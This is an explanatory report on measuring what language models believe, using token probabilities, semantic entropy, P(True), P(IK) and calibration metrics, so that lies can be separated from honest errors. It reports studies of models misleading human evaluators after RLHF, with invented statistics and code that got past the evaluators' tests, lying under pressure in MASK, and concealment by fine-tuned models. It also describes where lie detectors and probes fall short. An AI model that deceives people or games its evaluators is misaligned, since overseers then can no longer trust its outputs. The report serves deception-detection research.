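# Token probabilities and self-reported confidence as graded measures of what a language model knows

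## Why a deception label needs a measure of what the model knew

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a piece of text). Assistants built from these models sometimes state falsehoods. AI safety researchers want to know which of those falsehoods are deceptive, because a model that misleads people with claims it knows are false needs a different remedy from one that lacks the correct information.

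Suppose a user asks an assistant for the capital of Australia and it answers Sydney. Perhaps the model knew the capital, answers Canberra in other conversations, and said Sydney because of something in this one. Or perhaps it never knew, and Sydney was the word that seemed the most likely. The answer is the same either way, so telling these explanations apart requires other evidence about the model. Three kinds of evidence come in degrees: the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, the confidence it states, and its judgement of whether a proposed answer is true.

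### Lies, errors and indifference

Under the traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies when they tell someone something they believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. Someone who wrongly announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction has made an honest error if they believe it. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery, though he is sure this is false. The comrade turns out to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. Checking a statement against the facts therefore cannot establish whether the speaker lied.

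Philosophers disagree about whether a lie requires an intention to deceive. This matters in practice for language models, because their intentions are even harder to establish than their beliefs. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, leaves intention out and counts as a lie any false statement that the model believes to be false. This report uses a similar working definition: to lie is to assert something one believes to be false.

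The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a speaker who is neither lying nor honestly mistaken. A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, but the bullshitter, in Frankfurt's technical use of the word, does not care what is true and, as a review in Philosophy Now notes, may turn out to be right. The description fits text predictors well, and researchers have built a Bullshit Index to measure this indifference to truth in language models, discussed later with the other graded scores.

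Belief comes in degrees, but the traditional definition of lying doesn't account for this. In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili imagines that Kermit thinks there is a 25% chance that a jar contains cookies, but tells Elmo that it does. Kermit does not fully believe the statement is false, yet most people would call it a lie. Marsili proposes that a speaker lies when they are more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. Under this definition, cases near 50% are borderline, and a lie is more serious the more confident the speaker is that the statement is false.

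Another view, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people who flatly assert something they have no opinion about are also lying. Krauss, whom Marsili is answering, judges speakers by the damage they expect to do. Suppose a speaker is 51% sure of a claim and expects to move a listener's confidence in it from 50% to 80%. The speaker expects to leave the listener further from the speaker's own estimate, and in Krauss's view is to blame in the way a liar is. Marsili replies that intuitions about such a case are too weak to decide anything. These views draw the line at different levels of confidence, but applying any of them requires knowing how confident the speaker was.

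### People misled after preference training

Most assistants owe their manner to preference training, which is training on judgements of which response is better. The judgements come from people, or from models that stand in for people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to imitate the judgements and then adjust the language model until its responses earn high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods aim at approval, and approval parts company with truth wherever the judges are hurried or out of their depth. (Preference training also disturbs the match between a model's probabilities and its accuracy, a matter for a later section.)

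The case people usually cite is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which trained small models on two tasks. On QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. On APPS, a set of programming problems, it wrote a program and earned reward if the program passed the two easiest tests. Hired evaluators then had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program.

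Evaluators approved more of the model's outputs after RLHF, but correctness hardly changed. Wen and colleagues measured the evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as right, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on QuALITY with a reward model built for the task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% on APPS. The trained model invented statistics, picked convenient quotations and wrote tangled programs that got past the evaluators' own tests.

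A higher false positive rate doesn't by itself show that RLHF teaches models to deceive, although many readers took it as evidence of that. The rate is calculated from an output, a correct answer and a human verdict, so it doesn't measure what the model believed. A model that knows answer A is right and argues for B raises the rate, and so does a model that has no idea which is right but has learned to argue well for whatever it picks. Wen and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, similar to one that had caught the bad code of a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly. On their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing. That could mean that the probe missed the model's knowledge of its errors, or that the model had no such knowledge.

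A later re-examination makes ignorance the likelier explanation for much of the QuALITY result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they estimated that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough text to settle the question. The reward model never received the story. Under these conditions, the model could learn only to sound right, not to answer correctly. When they reran the training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

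Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full stories to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the cuts alone do not fully explain the original result. They reran only one of the two QuALITY set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues replied that any realistic account of human evaluation includes limited information. The false positive rates are still a valid record of how evaluators judged those outputs, but they are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. On most of the QuALITY training questions, the model could not have known the answer, so its invented quotations are closer to Frankfurt's indifference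 to truth than to lying.

### Asking twice

To account for belief, researchers usually question the model twice. They first ask under neutral conditions and take the answer as the model's belief. They then ask about the same matter under conditions that reward a false answer, and count a reversal as a lie.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version, with 1,500 examples. Each example has a proposition with a blank to fill (the US poverty rate in 2020 "was" or "was not" above 5%), the true value, a pressure prompt that puts honesty in conflict with another goal, and neutral prompts about the same proposition. The model answers the pressure prompt once and the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two further indirect questions test whether the belief is consistent. A second language model extracts from the responses the value each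 one states, and a program compares the values. If the statement under pressure differs from the belief, the example counts as a lie. The models of early 2025 often lied by this measure, with Grok 2 lying on 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%.

If the neutral answers disagree with one another, Ren and colleagues record "no belief" and do not count a lie, whatever the model said under pressure. This is sensible, since nobody can contradict a belief they do not have. But the headline honesty score is one minus the lie rate over all examples, so an example without a belief raises the score as much as a truthful answer does. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that was accurate on only 23.0% of the propositions, lied on 13.1% and so scores as more honest than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ren and colleagues noticed this problem and also ran the comparison without the no-belief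 cases. Larger models still tended to be less honest, but the tendency was weaker.

Even when the test records a reversal, the deception label may be wrong. Ren and colleagues went back to GPT-4o after its answers and asked, out of character, whether it had been truthful. Its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of cases, which is decent support, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives reasons to doubt the label in individual cases. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security incident from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, and added stage directions about its ramrod posture and unwavering gaze. The benchmark would score this as a lie, but it reads more like a short story, and writing a character who lies is not itself lying.

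Ren and colleagues had tried to keep out obvious fiction, but when Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether the MASK prompts looked like ones they would meet in real use, most of the models found most of the prompts much less plausible than a control set from real users. (Asking the question may itself have planted the doubt, as they admit.)

The prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. With the MASK characters, a single line telling the model to stop role-playing was nearly always enough to make it drop the role. If Gemini believed it was Qwen in that conversation, its claim was sincere, and a neutral answer from another conversation is not evidence that Gemini was lying.

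Training raises the same problem. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to call the sky green, which lies only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the sky is green, or it may have picked up a reflex with no belief behind it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of publicly available models that other researchers had trained to conceal or misstate things, and found limited evidence that the models believed something other than what they said. They also point out that showing a model believes the opposite of what it says already amounts to detecting a lie, so a detector can be tested only on lies that somebody can already detect in at least one setting.

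### What the yes-or-no cut discards

Even if every reversal really is a misstatement of what the model believes, the label still discards information. A belief score is any number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the model takes a claim to be true. A model might have a score of 0.95 for one true statement and 0.55 for another, and deny both under pressure. If it always prints its most probable answer, it affirms both statements every time under neutral questioning, so the test records two beliefs and two lies of equal weight, even though the model was nearly sure of the first statement and only slightly favored the second.

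Letting the answers vary from run to run only partly helps. If each neutral answer is an independent draw at the model's own odds, three answers agree with probability 0.95³ + 0.05³, about 0.86, for the statement held at 0.95, and 0.55³ + 0.45³, about 0.26, for the one held at 0.55. The weakly held statement is therefore dropped as "no belief" about three times in four, but otherwise it counts in full. In roughly a third of the cases where it counts, all three draws give the false answer, so the test records the falsehood as the model's belief and scores the denial under pressure as honest. Extra consistency questions, like the indirect ones in MASK, would remove more of the weak cases but would not distinguish a statement held at 0.95 from one held at 0.75.

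Ordinary changes of wording can also reverse a model's answer, without any pressure. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took questions that a model got wrong and asked them again in up to 30 paraphrases that added no hints. They also varied the instructions and the way the model picks its words. If any version brought out the right answer, they classed the error as a semantic illusion, meaning that the model had the knowledge but the original wording didn't bring it out. If no version did, and the model never expressed doubt, they classed it as a confabulation. Semantic illusions complicate the choice between explanations in the Sydney example, because a model can know a fact and fail to produce it without hiding anything. Knowing the fact was also a matter of degree. For the median semantic illusion, a Gemma model answered correctly under only 17%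 of the paraphrases, and a Llama model under 13%.

Most research on hallucination, meaning false output that sounds plausible, has not separated confident error from uncertainty. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept distinct, but only 4 said their own work had done so. Anyone who uses a detector from this literature to judge deception should first check whether it responds to confident error or only to uncertainty.

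### Calibration and ranking

A belief score has to pass a test before it can support an accusation of deception. Nobody can observe a model's belief directly, but it is often easy to look up whether an answer is true. The standard test therefore uses neutral questions, where the model has no reason to misstate anything, and compares the score with how often the answers are right.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers to which the model gives 70% confidence, 70% are correct. The commonest measure of how far a score falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

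$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Say a model gives 100 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 70 are correct, and 100 at confidence 0.6, of which 60 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.10.

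The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It doesn't use bins, and a lower score is better. For the same 200 answers, it is 0.245.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how a score ranks cases. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The positive cases are correct answers for a confidence score and lies for a deception score. The AUROC for the 200 answers is about 0.55, because 30 of the 70 wrong answers have a confidence of 0.9, as high as any correct answer.

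Calibration and ranking are different virtues, and a score can have either without the other. Keep the same 200 answers, 130 right and 70 wrong, and change only the confidences:

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 100 answers, 0.6 on the other 100 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 on every answer | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 on every right answer, 0.2 on every wrong one | 0.46 | 0.248 | 1 |

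A constant score of 0.65 is perfectly calibrated, since 65% of the answers are right, but it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The score that uses only 0.4 and 0.2 separates them perfectly, though 0.4 is far too low for answers that are all right. Someone with a few labelled answers could correct this by reading 0.4 as "right" and 0.2 as "wrong", but no relabelling can make a constant score informative. The Brier score combines calibration and the ability to separate right from wrong answers in one number, so it barely distinguishes these three very different scores.

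Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on how the measure is used. An auditor who has time to read only the fifty most suspicious transcripts out of ten thousand needs good ranking and can tolerate poor calibration. But a claim that a model was 95% sure of the opposite of what it said requires good calibration, which a high AUROC does not guarantee.

Even good calibration is only indirect evidence that a score measures what a model believes, because calibration compares the score with whether the answers are correct. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception may believe it with 0.9 confidence. A score that measured this belief perfectly would be 0.9, but the answer would be wrong, and the ECE would count the discrepancy as an error in the score.

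## Token probabilities as a measure of knowledge

Before it writes each token, a language model computes a probability for every token it could write next. These probabilities are an obvious starting point for a belief score, because they are available for every answer without asking the model about its confidence. But each probability applies to a single token, so turning them into a belief score for a whole claim takes several steps.

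### From tokens to an answer

Take the question about Australia's capital again. Suppose the model splits "Canberra" into two tokens, "Can" and "berra". It gives "Can" a probability of 0.60 as the start of the answer and, with "Can" in place, gives "berra" 0.95. The chance of writing the whole word is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. In general, the answer likelihood of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is the product of its token probabilities:

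$$P(a\mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(a_i\mid q,\,a_{<i})$$

Here $a_i$ is the $i$-th of the answer's $n$ tokens and $a_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. The $n$ tokens should include the one that ends the answer, because otherwise the likelihood of "Volvo" would include the likelihood of every longer answer that begins with "Volvo".

Every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so long answers score low even if the model hesitates nowhere. Two tokens at 0.9 give 0.81, and ten tokens at 0.9 give 0.35. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

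$$P_{\mathrm{norm}}(a\mid q)=P(a\mid q)^{1/n}$$

Both answers now score 0.9. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that this adjustment often works in practice but has little theory behind it. It assumes that a model's uncertainty does not depend on the answer's length. That may be roughly true for some tasks, but in a trivia quiz with short reference answers, the model is often less certain when its answer is long.

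Length normalisation can also obscure a low-probability token among high-probability ones. Suppose the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra." in seven tokens, counting the full stop, and assigns a probability of 0.3 to "Canberra" and 0.99 to each of the other six. The plain product is 0.28, close to the model's confidence in the city, but the length-normalised score is 0.83, mainly because of the six tokens that any answer to the question would share.

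Multiple-choice questions avoid the length problem, because a single letter stands for the whole answer. The model sees options A to D, and one reads the probability of each letter as the next token. Some probability always goes elsewhere, for instance to "The" as the start of a sentence, so one divides by the total for the letters:

$$P_{\mathrm{option}}(A)=\frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)+P(C)+P(D)}$$

If a model gives the four answer letters of a multiple-choice question probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, option A scores 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) notes that this distribution over letters is often calibrated for base models, which have learned only to predict text. The score can mislead when the letters' total probability is small. Probabilities of 0.006, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001 also give option A a score of 0.6,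 even though the model had a 99% chance of writing something else. Checking the total before relying on the score helps catch such cases.

A test can also compare the probabilities of the options' full texts instead of their letters, but then different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of "computer" and "PC". If "computer" is the right answer and "PC" is not listed, the probability the model gives to "PC" doesn't count toward the right answer, and a wrong option with no synonyms may score higher. They correct for this by comparing each option's probability given the question with its probability in that kind of task without the question.

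*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two, redistributing it cannot change which option ranks first. With 0.50 and 0.35 on the top two options and 0.10 outside the list, the top option stays first, though 0.50 still might not be a reliable measure of the model's confidence.

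### Grouping answers by meaning

The problem is worse for open questions, which have no list of options. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". Judged by the probability of "Paris" alone, the model seems only 50% sure. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, and their combined probability is 0.9.

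A model that gave 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "Rome" and 0.1 to "London" would produce exactly the same three numbers, and it really would be torn. To tell these cases apart, Kuhn and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the answers that share a meaning $c$ and compute the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, over meanings instead of wordings:

$$\mathrm{SE}(q)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid q)\,\log P(c\mid q),\qquad P(c\mid q)=\sum_{a\in c}P(a\mid q)$$

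Entropy over meanings is zero when one meaning has all the probability. Entropy over wordings is 0.94 for both models. Entropy over meanings is also 0.94 for the model that split its probability between Paris and Rome, but it is 0.33 for the model that mostly varied its phrasing.

Nobody can list every way of saying "Paris", so the method works from a sample. The model answers the same question several times, with each token drawn at random according to its probability. A smaller model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Its input includes the question, because "Paris" alone implies nothing about France. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of these judgements by hand, the smaller model was right on 92.7% for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. Fewer than 20 answers per question were often enough, and the entropy over the groups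 was a better predictor of whether the model was right than the entropy over wordings.

Later versions changed how the answers are grouped and counted. *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, from 2026, groups answers whose numerical representations are close together, so it doesn't need the pairwise test of implication. Discrete semantic entropy, which *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes, uses only the share of samples in each group. It needs no token probabilities, so it works with any model that can be asked a question more than once. Nakkiran and colleagues use an even simpler score. They have a strong language model reduce each response to a short answer, and the tested model's confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer.

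The share of samples that give an answer is only an estimate of that answer's probability. If the true probability of "Paris" in any wording is 0.9, the share has a standard error of about 0.09 with ten samples and 0.03 with a hundred. Entropy has a different drawback for studying deception, because it measures how spread out the answers to a question are, not which answer the model favors. A model that answers "Sydney" nine times in ten can have the same entropy as one that answers "Canberra" nine times in ten. Measuring belief in a particular claim requires the share of samples that express that claim.

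Like the beliefs in MASK, these scores have to come from a neutral prompt. If the prompt pressures the model to deny something, a likelihood of 0.95 for the denial shows only that the model will probably comply.

### Knowledge that the model does not write

Even under a neutral prompt, what a model tends to write may fall short of what it knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure the difference, and for that they needed a definition of knowledge that did not depend on any single answer. They start with a set of plausible answers to a question, some correct and some not, and a method for scoring them. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that method, is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher:

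$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\bigl[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\bigr]$$

$\Omega$ is the set of such pairs, $a$ is the correct answer in a pair, $\tilde a$ is the incorrect one, and $S$ is the score. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is an AUROC calculated within one question, except that a tie counts as a failure instead of half a success.

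One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, had six candidate answers to rank, two of them correct. The table gives its scores by four methods: answer likelihood, length-normalised likelihood, P(True), and a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct.

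| Candidate | Correct | Answer likelihood | Length-normalised | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
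| **Knowledge, $K_q$** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. Answer likelihood ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" but ranks "Volvo Buses" above none, so the model's knowledge is 3/8. Length normalisation moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", so one fewer pair is ranked correctly. The length-normalised scores also add up to more than 1, so they cannot be probabilities of competing answers. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and level with "BMW Group", and ranks "Volvo" above two, which gives 5/8. The classifier ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

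Grouping by meaning would not have helped here, because the two correct answers together have a likelihood of about 0.012, against 0.76 for BMW. The classifier's scores also have a weakness. The highest is only 0.465, so if the scores are read as probabilities, each of the six answers is probably wrong. $K_q$ measures ranking, so scores with a perfect $K_q$ can still be poorly calibrated.

Gekhman and colleagues ran this comparison on roughly 1,700 questions about who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label released a record. They chose these because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which are small models trained to follow instructions. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, and another language model marked the answers. On the 64% of questions where the reference answer never appeared,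 the researchers added it to the candidates by hand.

The classifier was trained on a separate set of questions that the model had answered correctly, with one right and one wrong answer to each. It measured more knowledge than any of the output-based scores did, for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, which would be the gap if the best output-based score were 0.50 and the classifier's were 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best output-based score throughout, so these models were better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one.

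On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was correct. On 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. Some of these cases could be bad luck in sampling, since an answer with a likelihood of 0.001 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. But such cases still made up 7.2% of questions under a stricter count, which required that no correct answer had appeared in any wording and that the reference answer's likelihood was below 0.01.

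The missing answers also limited how much the classifier could improve accuracy. The models got 21.2% of the questions right when they wrote the most probable token at each step, as is usual. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, because the most probable first token does not always lead to the most probable answer. Letting the classifier choose raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers added the reference answer to the candidates, the classifier chose correctly 32.0% of the time.

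The classifier's results may not entirely reflect the model's own knowledge. The classifier was trained on labelled examples and the output-based scores were not, so the comparison is somewhat lopsided. The classifier might also learn general signs of a plausible answer. To limit this, Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the training data and had the classifier rank rival answers to the same question, where such signs help less. It is harder to rule out a better output-based score, because the definition of hidden knowledge requires a comparison with every possible one and they compared three. They also used a single wording of each question, although their full definition averages over paraphrases. The paraphrase experiments of Kim and colleagues suggest that another wording would sometimes have brought out the answer.

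An answer's likelihood does not prove whether a model knows it. A model that gives "Canberra" a likelihood of 0.01 under a neutral prompt may still hold information that ranks Canberra above Sydney, and the 0.761 for "BMW" shows that a high likelihood is not proof of knowledge either.

An auditor who relies on answer likelihood to judge whether a model lied will clear some models that had the right answer stored somewhere. But a model that fails to produce an answer in 1,000 attempts, with nothing to gain from withholding it, is hardly concealing it. Its failure is closer to having a word on the tip of the tongue, a comparison that Gekhman and colleagues make. If a classifier found that the information was present, that would be weak evidence of deception unless the model could also use the information when it answered.

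### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This changes what the answer's probability means, because the model computes it from text that includes the reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be B", the model will give B a probability close to 1, however doubtful the reasoning was.

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, on a multiple-choice test of common sense and a moderation task where the model labels a prompt "Safe" or "Unsafe". Each model answered each question 64 times. The models gave the final token a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and task. On the common-sense test, the smallest model did so in nearly every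 response but answered only about two thirds of the questions correctly.

Yaldiz and colleagues then took questions that the model had answered with near certainty and replaced its reasoning with reasoning that it had written for a different question and that led to a different answer. The model switched to the answer that the new reasoning supported in 92% to 100% of cases, usually with a probability close to 1. If the final token reflected the model's own view of the question, the swap should have made the model at least somewhat less certain. They conclude that the final token is an extraction step, in which the model copies out the conclusion of the text above it.

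The models had at most 8 billion parameters and came from one family, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. The experiment also leaves open whether the reasoning contains signs of doubt, such as an option the model considered at length before dropping. But the result fits the way these models generate text, and it rules out the simplest way of scoring their beliefs. A model might work out that a statement is true, decide in its reasoning to deny it, and then write "false" with a probability of 0.99, which would measure how faithfully it carried out that decision.

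The likelihood of an answer still exists for a reasoning model, but it is an average over all the chains of reasoning $r$ that the model might have written:

$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_{r}P(r\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,\,r)$$

If the last factor is always close to 0 or 1, the sum is the probability that the reasoning ends in answer $a$, which can be estimated by asking the question many times and counting the conclusions. A model that reasons its way to A in seven runs out of ten has an answer likelihood of about 0.7 for A, even though each run gives its final answer a probability near 1. Counting conclusions is therefore a better measure than reading the final token's probability, but it is not reliable. Nakkiran and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning disrupts the calibration of sampled answers even in base models.

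### Which interfaces still give out token probabilities

Developers can always read token probabilities from their own models, but outsiders depend on what commercial interfaces return, and the interfaces for the leading closed models now return very little of this information.

| Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
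| Anthropic: Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No |
| Google: Gemini 3.x | No |
| Open-weight models on DeepInfra | Yes, with up to 20 alternatives for each token |

According to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for token probabilities unless reasoning effort is "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer. (The guide does not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.) Even with reasoning off, such requests have sometimes failed. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users testing models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 could usually get the probability of the token that the model chose, but some requests for the alternatives returned a server error.

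In July 2025, Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced token probabilities for Google's Gemini as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. By August 2026 the newer models no longer returned them, and a reply on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, said this was intended for the 3.x models. The user who had asked about it reported that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. Anthropic lets developers use Claude through software written for OpenAI's models, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for token probabilities as "ignored" and the matching field in the response as "always empty".

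Open-weight models are the main exception, since anyone with the hardware can run them and read the probability of any token. Hosting companies such as DeepInfra also return the probability of each token a model generates. These probabilities are enough to calculate the likelihood of the model's own answer, and usually to compare option letters, but not to make the comparison in the Volvo example, which needs a score for answers like "Volvo Buses" that the model would never have written.

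For the strongest closed models, an outside auditor has to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. Anthropic's compatible interface returns one answer per request, so 1,000 samples take 1,000 requests. On recent Claude models, it also fixes a setting called top_p at 0.99, so at each step the model chooses only among the most likely tokens that together make up 99% of the probability. If the right answer begins with a token from the remaining 1%, it will never appear, however many samples the auditor takes.

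## Asking the model whether its answer is true

Answer likelihood depends on the wording of an answer as well as on what the model knows. Researchers can also have the model assess itself: they can show it an answer and ask whether it is true, train it to predict whether it will get a question right, or have it write down how confident it is. The resulting scores, called P(True), P(IK) and verbalized confidence, measure different things and can differ for the same fact.

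### P(True): judging one answer

P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study of base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The prompt contains a question, a proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and stops where the model has to choose. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A) True".

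The researchers had found that their largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the lettered options of multiple-choice questions. But a model can do well on such questions by comparing the options, without judging whether any of them is true. To test this, they replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and calibration got worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model avoided the new option, and showing it twenty worked examples did not help.

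Asking about one answer at a time worked better. Kadavath and colleagues took correct answers and randomly chosen wrong ones from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, and asked the models to judge each one separately. The largest model's P(True) was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

The model had more difficulty judging its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues tested this on trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, short programs and passages with a missing last word. Without worked examples, P(True) usually stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated, though it tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Adding twenty worked examples improved calibration much more than it improved the separation between right and wrong answers. One likely reason for the difficulty is that a model writes only answers it rates as at least somewhat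 plausible, so its mistakes are the kind it is worst at spotting. Models of every size could more easily judge answers that smaller models had written.

Showing the model several of its own attempts before it judged an answer improved P(True) on all the tasks with short answers, but helped less on programs and maths problems. In one example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the prompt lists five earlier answers: James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson. The model then has to judge "James Monroe". The list may help because it shows the model which answers it tends to repeat, in which case P(True) partly reflects answer likelihood.

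With these aids, the largest model's answers were far more likely to be correct when P(True) was above 0.5 than overall. This advantage grew with model size, so the ability to check answers improved faster with size than the ability to produce them.

### P(IK): predicting success from the question

P(IK), short for "I know", is a prediction of whether the model will answer a question correctly. Its only input is the question. To train the predictor, Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each training question 30 times and marked the answers. If 20 of the 30 were correct, the target was 20/30, or about 0.67. They then added a small output layer to the model and trained it together with the rest of the model to minimise

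$$L=-\bigl[s\log p+(1-s)\log(1-p)\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the share of correct answers and $p$ is the prediction. The loss for each question is lowest when $p=s$, so the layer learns to output the model's success rate. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training the model to write this number as a percentage, but saw no major gains and kept the separate layer.

A model can have a high success rate on a question without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. There are 74 of them, so a model that picks numbers from that range at random would have a success rate of about 0.74.

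They then tested whether a predictor trained only on trivia would work on other tasks, and compared it with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python programs. Neither was trained on the maths problems. The table gives the results for the largest model. The positive cases for the AUROC are the questions the model usually gets right.

| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
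|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

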